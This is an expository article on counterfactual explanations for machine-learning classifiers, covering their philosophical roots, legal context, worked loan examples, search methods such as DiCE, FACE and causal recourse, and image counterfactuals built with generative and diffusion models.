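# Counterfactual explanations for trust, insight and model improvement in machine learning

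## What a counterfactual explanation is and what it is used for

A counterfactual explanation explains a single decision of a machine-learning model by describing a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision. In the usual example, a bank's software refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells her that it would have granted the loan if she had earned £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining automated decisions with statements of this kind, and much of the later work builds on that paper.

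Software like the bank's is a classifier, which sorts each input into one of a few classes, here "grant" and "refuse". The input consists of features, the items of information about the applicant. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two. The bank adds her income in thousands of pounds to five times the number of years she has held her job, and lends to anyone who reaches 60. With £30,000 and three years, she gets 45. The decision boundary, which separates the inputs that lead to a loan from those that don't, consists of the combinations that total exactly 60. She would reach it with an income of £45,000 and the same three years, or with her present income and six years in the job. Each of these is a counterfactual explanation, an input close to the original one that receives a different decision from the model. Which is closer depends on how much income is treated as equivalent to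 a year in the job, and someone has to decide that before a computer can search for the closest input.

In the general form that Wachter and colleagues give, a counterfactual explanation lists the values of certain variables that led to a score, and other values that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same. The altered values should differ from the real ones as little as possible, though Wachter and colleagues think that several explanations changing different variables will often help a person more than the single closest one. The explanation doesn't describe the inside of the model. A small neural network they tested, with 40 neurons, has 941 adjustable weights, and it is hard to imagine a letter that would explain to an applicant what those weights do together, whereas she can follow a statement about her income.

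### Where the idea came from

Philosophers studied sentences of the form "if S were the case, Q would be the case" long before such sentences were used to explain classifiers. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) traces the machine-learning use back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who proposed a test for the truth of such sentences in 1968 and 1973. Under this test, the sentence is true if Q holds in the possible world most like ours in which S holds. Lewis conceded that similarity between worlds was the weak point of his theory, and the choice between pounds and years raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

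Wachter and colleagues also drew on the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition so that q explains why S believes p if S would not believe p were q false, even if q is a bad reason to believe p. Their example is someone who thinks a person is trustworthy because he is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief but has no bearing on honesty. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation of a classifier describes what its output depends on, which may be a silly or unlawful basis for a decision.

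*Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) summarises Tim Miller's survey of psychological research on how people explain things to each other. Miller concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive (they explain why one thing happened rather than another), pick a few causes out of many, suit the listener, and gain little from probabilities. The sentence about the loan fits this description well, because it contrasts the refusal with a grant, mentions only income, and needs no statistics.

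Wachter and colleagues wanted such sentences to help the person affected by the decision in three ways. She should be able to understand why it went against her, contest it, and see what she would have to change to get a different result. The bank's letter helps somewhat with each. It shows that income counted, gives her grounds for a complaint if the bank has her income wrong, and otherwise shows her what to wait for before she applies again. Researchers use the term recourse for a change that the affected person can make in the world to get a different decision. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, their review of 39 papers that propose ways of computing counterfactuals, that recourse depends on the bank keeping the same model in the meantime.

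The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prompted the 2017 paper, whose reading of the law is now out of date. Wachter and colleagues held that the regulation contained no binding right to an explanation, and they proposed that companies should give counterfactuals anyway. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on the case of a customer in Austria. An operator had refused her a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). In the judgment, available on the free legal database BAILII, the judges recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how such a decision came about. They added that a national court could find it sufficiently clear to tell people how far a variation in their data would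 have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

### What it is easily confused with

A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. Suppose that the average applicant at the imaginary bank earns £40,000 and has been in their job for four years, for a total of 60 points. One common scoring method then gives the refused applicant minus ten for income and minus five for time in the job, which together make up the 15 points she lacks. Because the bank's formula is a simple sum, she could work out from these scores what would have been enough. She could not do this with the scores for a neural network, since an extra £1,000 may not have the same effect at £30,000 as at £44,000. The counterfactual explanation gives the missing amount, but the version with the higher income leaves out her short time in the job, which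 also counted against her.

Verma and colleagues use an applicant called Alice to distinguish counterfactual explanations from attributions. "Credit score was too low" is an attribution-like answer to why the bank refused her. An extra $10,000 of income, or a new master's degree, is a counterfactual answer to what she could do next. They write that counterfactual explanations do not explicitly answer the "why", although Wachter and colleagues list understanding why as their first aim. The disagreement seems smaller than these statements suggest, because a counterfactual gives one difference that would have been enough to change the decision, and a person can learn some of the reasons from it, but not all of them or their relative weight.

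Adversarial examples are harder to distinguish from counterfactual explanations. An adversarial example is an input changed in a way that means nothing to a person but alters the model's decision, such as a photograph with faint noise added that looks the same as before but that the classifier now puts in an absurd class. Both are computed by searching for the nearest input with a different output. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) derived conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent, and upper bounds on how much their results can differ. Wachter and colleagues called the adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but thought the two differed in practice because work on adversarial examples tended to spread tiny changes over many variables instead of altering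 a few, and the resulting images seemed to lie slightly outside the space of real ones.

Browne and Swift reject both distinctions. Other researchers had fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, and that change explains nothing despite involving so few variables. Adversarial images also still work after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera, so it is odd to call them impossible. Browne and Swift argue that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples because they change features that mean something to people, such as income, rather than the brightness of one pixel.

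Freiesleben instead requires an adversarial example, unlike a counterfactual explanation, to produce a *wrong* output. In his loan example, a counterfactual explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. In the adversarial example, she gets the loan by falsely claiming to own two pets, which is a wrong output because her circumstances have not changed. This would not count as adversarial under Browne and Swift's test, because number of pets is a meaningful feature. Freiesleben also lets an adversarial example be further from the original input, as long as it is close enough to work. His definition suits someone guarding a system against fraud, but Browne and Swift's is more useful for learning about the model, because a change that a person can interpret is informative even when the model responds to it wrongly.

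The last source of confusion is the word "counterfactual" itself. In causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect, a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in the world, whereas a counterfactual explanation concerns what the model would have output. The bank correctly told the applicant with £30,000 and three years in her job that she would pass with £45,000 and everything else the same. But if she moves to a new job at £45,000, her time in the job resets to zero, her total is 45, and the model refuses her again. Wachter and colleagues concede that such unforeseen links can make a counterfactual a poor guide to action. They deliberately left out causal models because these are very hard to build and to explain to a layperson, and Freiesleben notes that later work on recourse has brought them back.

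The difference between changing a model's score and changing the outcome it predicts matters just as much when nobody is applying for anything. Wachter and colleagues also trained a network to score women's risk of diabetes, and one of its explanations is that a woman would have had a score of 0.51 if her serum insulin level had been 154.3. This doesn't show whether a treatment that brought her insulin to that level would change her chance of falling ill, and the network could be useless for answering that question even if it predicts the disease quite well.

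### Trust, insight and improvement

The aims in the 2017 paper are all those of the person the decision affects. Other people also read explanations, and they have different decisions to make.

A loan officer who can overrule the software has to judge whether to trust its output. Her trust can be assessed by her reliance, meaning whether she follows the model in her own decision. Suppose the software is right in 80 cases out of 100. If she always follows it, she gets 80 right. If the explanations lead her to reject 15 of the 20 wrong outputs and 5 of the correct ones, she gets 90. If they only make her more comfortable following every output, she still gets 80. The explanations succeed when her reliance matches the system's quality, with little over-reliance (following it when it is wrong) and little under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). Wachter and colleagues describe building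 trust as essential to the acceptance of automated decisions, but people might also accept a bad system if its explanations sound reasonable. Only experiments with people can show whether an explanation produces well-matched reliance or only acceptance.

Auditors and researchers want insight into the model. In *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, Shukla (2025) gives the typical example of asking whether a classifier labels a photograph "cow" because of the animal's shape or because of the grassland behind it. The explanation succeeds if the reader's resulting beliefs about the model are correct. One way to check is to ask her to predict what the model will do with inputs she has not seen, since her feeling that she understands the model is not enough.

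Developers read explanations to improve a model, and the fault they most need help with is reliance on a spurious feature. Such a feature correlates with the correct answer in the training data but does not determine it. A model that scores well on its test data by relying on a spurious feature is called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that answered sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans did well only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, because he stopped tapping when the questioner unknowingly made a slight head movement.

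The standard image example, which Verma and colleagues retell, is a classifier that took a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. Its makers had set this up deliberately, by training it on pictures in which the wolves stood in snow, so it shows what can go wrong and not how often it does. (The same review also reports, as a real event, an army classifier that told tanks apart by the weather in the photographs. Nobody seems to have found the original study, and it is safer to treat that one as a parable.)

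If the wolves in the test pictures also stand in snow, the test score will not reveal that the model relies on the snow. A counterfactual explanation might reveal it by showing that the label changes when grass replaces the snow and the animal stays the same. The developer then has to decide whether this reliance is a fault and, if so, whether to change the training pictures or the training itself. The repair succeeds if the model makes fewer errors on pictures in which animal and background are no longer correlated.

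An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Freiesleben remarks that a model engineer could use the applicant's own explanation for debugging. She would probably learn little from one about salary and outstanding loans, since a bank ought to consider those. An explanation that two more pets would have secured the loan amounts to fraud as advice, but it shows an engineer something to repair. Both explanations may be useless to the loan officer. Knowing that £45,000 would have been enough shows her where the boundary lies near this applicant, but she needs other information to judge whether it is in the right place.

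The clearest case is in Wachter and colleagues' own results. They trained the network with the 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, and asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. For a white student with an exam score of 18.3, the answer was a score of 34.9. For a black student with 28.0, it was a score of 33.5 *and being white*, which shows that this student's prediction depends on race. The white student's explanation is also accurate, and she could act on it by retaking the exam. But as Wachter and colleagues themselves warn, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

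## Computing a counterfactual for tabular data

In tabular data, every case has the same named fields, such as a loan applicant's income, years in the job and number of late payments. To explain a model's decision about one case, an explainer (the program that computes counterfactuals) searches for a similar case that the model decides differently. The definition of "similar" has a large effect on the resulting explanation.

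### The search as an optimisation problem

Let x be the applicant's record, x′ an altered record and f the model. The explainer looks for the x′ at the smallest distance d(x, x′) from the original, on condition that f(x′) equals the desired output y′. For a complicated model it is hard to describe which records meet this condition, so Wachter and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. Their explainer minimises

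λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term grows as the output moves away from the desired one, the second grows as the record moves away from the original, and λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) puts λ in front of the distance instead, but raising it there would pull x′ back towards the original record.

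For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the size of each change by the median absolute deviation (MAD) of its feature, then adding up the results (the L1 norm). The MAD of income, for example, is the median of the absolute differences between each person's income and the median income. Dividing by the MAD puts pounds and years on a common scale and lets a feature that varies a lot between people change a lot while adding little to the distance. A few extreme values can inflate the standard deviation but hardly affect the MAD. Using the L1 norm also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to put into a sentence.

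Their law-school network shows how the choice of distance changes the counterfactual. The white student who needed an exam score of 34.9 instead of 18.3 for an average prediction had an earlier grade average of 2.7. With squared changes and no scaling, the search barely changed her grades or score and set her race to minus 1, although the data record race as 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search once with race at 0 and once with race at 1, and kept the closer result, which was an exam score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. Scaling by the standard deviation gave a score of 34.1 and a grade average of 2.9. Only the L1 norm with the MAD, which produced the score of 34.9, did not change her grades.

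### A loan example

A smaller model makes it possible to follow the arithmetic. Suppose that a bank computes

z = −4 + 0.05 × income in thousands of pounds + 0.3 × years in job − 0.5 × late payments

and converts z into a probability of approval, 1/(1 + e^−z). It lends when the probability is at least 0.5, which means when z is at least 0. An applicant with an income of £40,000, two years in her job and two late payments has z = −4 + 2 + 0.6 − 1 = −2.4 and a probability of 0.083. The bank refuses her.

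She is 2.4 points short. Raising her income alone to £88,000 would close the gap, since the extra £48,000 adds 48 × 0.05 = 2.4. Raising her time in the job alone to ten years would also close it. Removing both late payments would add only 1, so changing that feature alone is not enough. Suppose the MAD is £10,000 for income and two years for time in the job, and the standard deviations are £20,000 and 2.5 years.

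| Change | New value | Distance in MADs | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone | £88,000 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Years in job alone | 10 years | 4.0 | 3.2 |

With the MAD, the nearest counterfactual is that she would have got the loan after ten years in her job. With the standard deviation, it is that she would have got the loan with an income of £88,000. Both statements are true of the same model, applicant and decision, so the explanation depends on the choice of scale. A few very rich applicants could cause this difference, because they would raise the standard deviation of income and leave its MAD almost unchanged.

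If the explainer squares the changes (still in MADs) before adding them, it spreads the change across both features, and the counterfactual becomes an income of about £59,700 and 6.7 years. The third feature, late payments, can cause another problem. If more than half of the bank's applicants have no late payments, the MAD for that feature is zero, and the programmer has to substitute another number before computing the distance.

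The example also shows why λ has to rise. Suppose distance is measured in MADs and the target probability is 0.5. At λ = 10, leaving the record unchanged incurs a penalty of 10 × (0.083 − 0.5)², or about 1.7. This is less than the distance of 4 needed to reach the boundary, and the total is lowest when nothing changes. At λ = 100, the best solution moves her to 9.55 years and a probability of 0.467. At λ = 1,000, it moves her to 9.96 years and 0.497. Raising λ further can bring the solution as close to the boundary as desired, but it always stops slightly short, so somebody must decide how close is enough or set the target slightly above 0.5.

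### Further demands on the answer

Closeness can conflict with other properties that people want from a counterfactual, such as sparsity, which means changing few features. The mixed answer of £59,700 and 6.7 years involves smaller changes than either single-feature answer, but it is harder to take in. Verma and colleagues note that people find shorter explanations easier to understand, and that a programmer can add a penalty for each changed feature. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) instead increase sparsity after finding a counterfactual. They restore the numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the decision stays changed.

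Some features cannot change, or can change in only one direction. Telling a loan applicant that she would have been approved if she were ten years younger does not help her. An explainer can restrict its search to records that keep race and birthplace the same and never lower age. It can also respect limits that the person sets, such as a ceiling on the income she could hope to earn. These restrictions are reasonable when the goal is advice, but they would be a mistake in an audit. Mothilal and colleagues explained a classifier trained on American bail data, and one of their counterfactuals was that a defendant would have been granted bail had he been white. An explainer that held race fixed could not have produced that counterfactual. An institution that wants both advice and an audit needs to run the search twice with different settings.

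Plausibility, or how much a counterfactual looks like a case that could occur in the data, is harder to ensure. A law student with a grade average of 8.4 is obviously implausible, but a combination of ordinary values can be just as implausible, such as a doctorate at age 19. Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that classifiers tend to be less reliable where there are few training examples, especially near the decision boundary. If a bank's model approves an applicant in such a region, she may be unable to repay the loan.

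Their method, FACE (short for "feasible and actionable counterfactual explanations"), proposes only cases that exist in the data, and it requires a chain of similar cases leading from the applicant to the proposed one. It first links every pair of records that lie within a chosen distance of each other. The length of each link is the distance between the two records multiplied by a factor that is larger where data are scarce (in the experiments, minus the logarithm of the estimated density halfway between them). The program then deletes links that represent impossible changes, such as a change of sex. It marks as possible destinations the records that the model approves with enough confidence and that have enough other records around them. Finally, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the shortest chain from the applicant to any of these destinations. FACE can therefore choose a more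 distant counterfactual over a closer one if the chain to the closer one crosses a region with little data.

Poyiadzi and colleagues showed this on an artificial data set with two features and on two images of a handwritten zero, which turned into an eight by way of other zeros. On the artificial data, strict settings produced no counterfactual and very loose ones produced a bad one, so the user has to find settings in between. The method can also need a lot of memory. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), one common implementation needs memory that grows with the square of the number of records, and the paper's experiments used only a fraction of the data for this method. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) avoids the single large network of links by starting from a known counterfactual and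 building links only between it and the applicant.

A more basic problem with the chain is that it consists of different people. A bank may have many customers earning £40,000, £50,000 and £60,000 without any of them having moved from one income to the next. Dense data along the chain shows that there are people at each point, but it is at best weak evidence that one person can move from each point to the next.

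### Several answers, or a range of answers

The nearest counterfactual depends on a chosen scale, so it seems sensible to show more than one. Wachter and colleagues found several by starting the search from different random points and keeping the distinct results. Mothilal and colleagues objected that such searches often end at the same result, and they built diversity (the degree to which the counterfactuals change different features) into the objective of their method, DiCE. It searches for all k counterfactuals at once, minimising the average penalty for a wrong decision plus the average distance from the original, minus a measure of diversity.

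This measure is the determinant of a matrix with an entry of 1/(1 + distance) for each pair of counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals at a distance δ from each other, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + δ)². Two nearly identical counterfactuals, with δ = 0.1, score 0.17. At δ = 3 they score 0.94, and moving them further apart barely raises the score, so there is little to gain in variety from extreme counterfactuals. DiCE also changes the penalty so that it drops to zero once z reaches 1, a probability of about 0.73, because aiming at a probability of exactly 1 would push incomes up to absurd levels.

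Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on models trained on four data sets (income, two kinds of credit, and bail), with 500 cases from each. Almost all of its counterfactuals changed the decision, however many they requested, while the success rate of the methods without a diversity term fell as the number rose. On the LendingClub loan data, with ten counterfactuals per case, numerical features varied up to eleven times as much between DiCE's counterfactuals as between those of the other methods. The comparison of success rates somewhat favors DiCE, because duplicates counted as failures and methods without a diversity term are bound to produce more of them. But DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original cases than those of the other methods. In a benchmark of several explainers, *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) reports that a variant of DiCE that samples features at random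 changes more of them as the user requests more counterfactuals.

Each counterfactual in a list is still an exact point, which a person will rarely hit. The closest ones also lie right on the decision boundary, so an applicant who aims for ten years in her job but reapplies a month early is refused again. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) instead computes a range for each feature, such that the model approves every combination of values within the ranges.

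Suppose that the loan applicant wants a margin of £2,000 on her income and one year on her time in the job. The method alternates between two searches. One finds the nearest counterfactual, which is ten years as before. The other looks within the margins for the combination that fares worst, and finds £38,000 and nine years, where z is −0.4. The first search now has to find a record that would pass even with that shortfall, and it moves to 11.3 years. The second search finds no combination that fails, so the procedure stops. The applicant learns that the bank would approve her with any income from £38,000 to £42,000 combined with any time in the job from 10.3 to 12.3 years. (In this model, more of either would do no harm. In a model with a less regular boundary, the upper limits would matter as well.)

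For neural networks of a common type, Maragno and colleagues prove that the procedure ends after finitely many rounds, with the guarantee holding up to a small tolerance that the user sets. With decision trees, the two searches can alternate forever because the tree's output jumps between values. They solved this by replacing the jumps with slopes that leave the decisions unchanged except exactly on the boundary. The ranges apply only to numerical features, and the user must choose the margins. Wider margins are safer but put the target further away.

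### Matching the search to the model

The loan model is a weighted sum, so a person can work out its counterfactuals by hand. For other models, the right kind of search depends on the model's internal structure and whether the explainer has access to it.

A neural network's gradient measures how a small change in each feature would alter the output. Wachter and colleagues, like the original version of DiCE, follow the gradient step by step to search for a counterfactual, using the same kind of software that trains networks. This is convenient and works for large models, but the search can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but still far from the best.

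Gradients are useless for decision trees, which use a series of yes-or-no questions to sort cases into groups called leaves. The output is constant within a leaf, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction. Integer programming suits these models better. It describes the problem with linear inequalities and some variables that can only be 0 or 1, and good solvers exist for problems of this form. Maragno and colleagues use one such variable per leaf to record whether the counterfactual falls into it. The same method works for networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs, with one variable per unit to record which of the two applies. The solver can then prove that no closer counterfactual exists. Verma and colleagues describe these methods as fast but limited to models made up of linear pieces, whereas Maragno and colleagues call their own exact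 procedure computationally demanding. They also offer a faster version that confines all the ranges to one leaf of a tree, but its counterfactuals are further away.

A genetic search works even when the explainer can only submit cases to the model and read off the decisions. It keeps a population of altered records, discards those that score badly on distance from the original and on decision, combines and randomly alters the survivors, and repeats. CFNOW, a tool that *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes, takes a simpler approach, first finding any change that alters the decision, however large, and then improving on it. Neither method guarantees the closest counterfactual, and a failed search does not prove that none exists. An explainer's flip rate is the share of cases for which it finds a change that alters the decision. A low flip rate may therefore mean that the model's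 decisions are hard to change or that the search is poor, and only an exact method can distinguish between the two.

All these methods start from scratch for each applicant. The review by Verma and colleagues also covers methods that train a second model to produce counterfactuals directly. Training this model takes time, but it then produces each explanation quickly.

### Why a changed input is not yet recourse

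A counterfactual describes a record that the bank would approve, but the steps an applicant takes to reach it may change other features too. If she stays in her job and her pay rises by £1,000 a year, she is approved after just under seven more years, rather than the eight given by the counterfactual. If she changes jobs, which resets her time in the job, she needs a salary of £100,000, rather than the £88,000 given by the counterfactual. Both counterfactuals were correct about the model, but the first overstated the change she needed and the second understated it.

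Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, analyse this with causal models, which use equations to describe how each feature arises from others. In their example, a bank lends if a person's salary plus five times her savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of only $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose that people like her save 30% of their salary. To work out the effect of a raise, Karimi and colleagues first infer the part of her savings that this equation doesn't explain, which is the $2,500 beyond 30% of her salary. They then set her salary to $85,000, and finally recompute her savings as 30% of that plus the same $2,500, which makes $28,000. She therefore reaches $225,000 with a raise of $10,000 instead of $25,000.

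They prove that copying the changes in a counterfactual is, in general, guaranteed to work only if the features the person acts on don't affect any others. Instead of looking for the nearest record, they search for the set of actions that takes the least effort, accounting for all the effects of those actions. This also distinguishes features that can't change from those that can change only indirectly. A person can't directly change her credit score, for example, but it can change when she does something else, so a search that freezes it will miss some of her options.

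On a set of German credit data, for example, the ordinary method recommended that a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 wait six years. The causal method recommended that he wait one year and ask for $800 less. Across 50 refused applicants, the ordinary method's actions required on average 39% more effort when the model was a logistic regression (the same type as the loan example) and 65% more when it was a decision tree. The causal method picks the action that requires the least effort under an assumed causal model, and Karimi and colleagues used the same causal model to work out the consequences, so the ordinary method could not have done better. The experiment therefore measures how much there is to gain if the causal model is right. Its equations came from fitting straight lines to the data, which does not establish that the equations are right.

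The method also requires that nothing outside the model influence several of its features at once, and that the equations make it possible to infer from a person's record what is particular to her. Verma and colleagues, drawing on their experience at a company that monitors models, report in a short 2021 paper that most data sets come with no causal model and that a complete one is almost impossible to obtain. Records collected at a single point in time are not enough to learn one, so the researchers would prefer data that follow the same people over the years, which would also help with the doubts about FACE's chains. Until such data exist, they think even a partial causal model is useful. Some causal rules are known without statistics, such as that a master's degree takes time, and Mothilal and colleagues suggest discarding counterfactuals that break them. Their own explainer had recommended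 that people get married to raise their income, presumably because married people in the data earned more.

### When the model changes before the person does

Banks retrain their models as new data come in, but all the advice so far assumes that the model stays the same. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (Ferrario and Loi, 2020) describes a person who makes exactly the changes listed in a counterfactual, applies again, and is refused again because the bank has since retrained its model. In the loan example, this would happen if the constant fell from −4 to −4.5 after a bad year for repayments. The applicant who had worked for eight more years to reach z = 0 would then have z = −0.5.

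One way to guard against this is to look for a counterfactual that stays valid under any moderate change in the model's weights. The ranges of Maragno and colleagues do not guarantee this, as they show with a small geometric example. In the loan model, her range was centred at 11.3 years, where z is 0.4. If retraining lowers the weight of income from 0.05 to 0.035, her £40,000 contributes 0.6 points less and she fails, even at the centre of the range. Finding a counterfactual that is robust to retraining requires assuming a limit on how far the weights can move, and nobody knows this limit when the advice is given. Assuming a larger limit protects her against more changes but puts the counterfactual further from her current situation. For decision trees, it is difficult even to say what the limit would mean, because retraining can change the questions in the tree.

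The bank could also take on the risk. Wachter and colleagues suggested that it could agree by contract to grant the loan if the applicant meets the terms within a certain period. To help the bank keep such promises, Ferrario and Loi propose adding all the counterfactuals it has issued to the training data, labelled with the promised decision. The retrained model would then give the promised decision for most of them, though not all. My main doubt, which any lender would share, is that the added records are labelled with promises rather than observed repayments, and after a recession the bank may have promised a loan to someone who is now likely to default.

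Ferrario and Loi accept that a bank might collapse if it kept every promise in a severe downturn. They therefore propose that it state its conditions in advance, for example that it expects to honour 90% of its explanations, 70% if a given economic index falls below some level, and none in certain extreme cases. The simplest condition is an expiry date. A bank might well commit itself for a year, which would help an applicant who is about to get a raise, but not one whose nearest counterfactual is eight more years in the same job.

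## Generating counterfactual images

An image classifier receives a colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels as 49,152 numbers, three for each pixel. An explainer can search through these numbers as it searched through income and years in the job, by following the gradient until the decision changes, but the result explains nothing. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2022) shows a face that a classifier had labelled "not blond", taken from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. After the search, the classifier gave "blond" a probability of about 0.99, but the hair looked the same as before. The search had only added something like faint noise, which made the picture an adversarial example.

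A weighted sum like the loan model shows how this happens. Suppose that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that a picture has z = −2.4, which gives a probability of 0.083. Nobody would notice if each value shifted by 0.01 in whichever direction raises z. Each shift adds only 0.0001 to z, but all 49,152 together add 4.9 and raise the probability to about 0.93. Penalising the number of changed features, which helped with loans, doesn't help here. At least 240 values would have to change to bring z up to 0, even if each went from 0 to 1, and a reader would learn no more from 240 scattered specks than from the noise.

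Dombrowski and colleagues explain the problem geometrically. Most combinations of an image's 49,152 numbers look like television static, and realistic photographs occupy only a thin surface in the space of all combinations, called the data manifold. Moving along this surface turns one plausible picture into another, while moving off it adds noise. Following the gradient leads straight to the decision boundary, and in a space with so many directions, that path very probably leaves the surface. Distance in pixels is also misleading, because slightly rotating a handwritten digit changes many pixels even though the new image is close to the original along the manifold.

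One could instead train the classifier to resist noise, so that its gradients produce visible changes. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) object in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* that this tends to lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. It also replaces the model that needed explaining. The explainers below leave the classifier unchanged and search only among realistic pictures.

### Searching in a latent space

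The search used for tabular data can generate counterfactual images with one added condition, that the altered input x′ lie on the data manifold. FACE met a similar condition by proposing only existing records, but a collection of photographs rarely contains the same person with and without a smile. Image explainers therefore use a generative model, a neural network that learns from photographs to produce new ones. They get their meaningful features from this second network rather than from the classifier's hidden layers, which Browne and Swift had expected would need to be interpreted for an explanation to be satisfactory.

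Many generative models turn a list of numbers, or code, into a picture. The space of possible codes is the latent space. If g is the generative model and f the classifier's score for the desired class, the explainer starts from the code z of the original picture and repeats

z ← z + λ · ∂f(g(z))/∂z

until the classifier is confident enough. This is ordinary gradient ascent, except that it adjusts the code and not the pixels (λ is now the size of a step). By the chain rule, how strongly the picture responds to the code enters the resulting change twice. If the picture responds with strength 1 in a direction along the manifold and 0.01 in a direction off it, the first part of the step keeps its size and the second shrinks to a ten-thousandth.

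Dombrowski and colleagues' method, DiffeoCF, uses a normalizing flow, a generative model that converts every picture into exactly one code and back without losing information. Because the flow is reversible, each of its layers must be as large as the picture, which takes a lot of memory. For large pictures, they offer approximate versions that use an autoencoder or a generative adversarial network. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a shorter code and reconstructs it, usually losing some detail. A generative adversarial network has no built-in way of finding a picture's code, so the explainer has to search for one first.

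It is unclear how far this keeps the search on the manifold. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) holds that samples are guaranteed to stay on the *learned* manifold if one changes only the starting code, but not if one changes intermediate stages of generation. In a three-dimensional example in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024), however, a flow represented a hole in the data poorly, and plain steps in latent space let counterfactuals stray into regions without data. The two papers can both be right, because a generative model's learned manifold consists of everything the model can produce, including things that never occur in the data. The 2024 paper addresses the problem by penalizing paths through sparse regions, much as FACE does.

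*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) introduces DiVE, which also searches in a latent space, but with an encoder and decoder that are not exact inverses. They are trained to make each number in the code represent a separate concept. DiVE looks for several changes to the code at once, each producing a counterfactual. Its objective rewards changing the decision and penalises changes to the pixels and the code, as well as pairs of counterfactuals that alter the code in similar ways.

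Rodríguez and colleagues wanted to avoid trivial counterfactuals. The obvious way to change a smile classifier's decision is to add or remove a smile, and a developer learns little from that. DiVE therefore estimates how strongly each number in the code affects the classifier, divides the numbers into groups, and searches within each group separately, so that only some of the counterfactuals can use the most influential numbers. In one example, the decision changes although the man in the picture is still bald, which reveals a weakness in the classifier. Rodríguez and colleagues assume that the most influential numbers usually represent the attribute the classifier is supposed to detect. In a wolf classifier that relies mainly on snow, however, those numbers would represent the snow, and the counterfactual that DiVE would treat as the most trivial would be the one the developer most needs.

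### Searching with a diffusion model

Later explainers mostly use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. In training, a program mixes more and more random noise into photographs until nothing else remains, and a network learns to undo this one step at a time. If it starts from pure noise, the network produces a new picture. If it starts from a photograph with a moderate amount of noise, it produces a similar photograph, since the noise has destroyed the fine detail but not the layout. The noisy version of a picture x is

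√α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

where ε is the noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. At α = 0.81, each pixel value shrinks to 90% of its original size and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.44. The more noise the explainer adds, the more the picture can change, and the less it may resemble the original.

However, the classifier learned from clean pictures, so its output on noisy ones may mean little. ACE, introduced by Jeanneret and colleagues in 2023, therefore uses the diffusion model as a filter. It adds a little noise to the current picture, removes the noise, and gives the result to the classifier. Then it traces the gradient back through the denoising steps and adjusts the picture. The filter removes faint adversarial noise, so the search has to find changes that remain after filtering. For the CelebA faces, Jeanneret and colleagues added noise up to level 5 of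 50 and took 50 search steps, for a reported total of about 500 denoising steps per explanation.

The filter can also alter parts of the picture that are irrelevant to the decision, such as the hairstyle when the target is a smile. ACE therefore marks the regions that changed most and runs a final round of denoising with RePaint, which fills in missing parts of pictures. At each step, ACE replaces everything outside the marked regions with the original photograph plus a matching amount of noise, so the finished picture differs from the original only inside them.

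A year earlier, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) had proposed DiME in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*. DiME adds noise only once, then removes it step by step. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushes the picture towards the desired class while a second term keeps it close to the original. If the decision doesn't change, DiME gives the classifier more weight and starts again, much as Wachter and colleagues raised λ. To get a clean picture for the classifier, DiME runs the rest of the denoising to the end at each step. In the CelebA experiments, which start from noise level 60, this adds 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 extra denoising steps per attempt.

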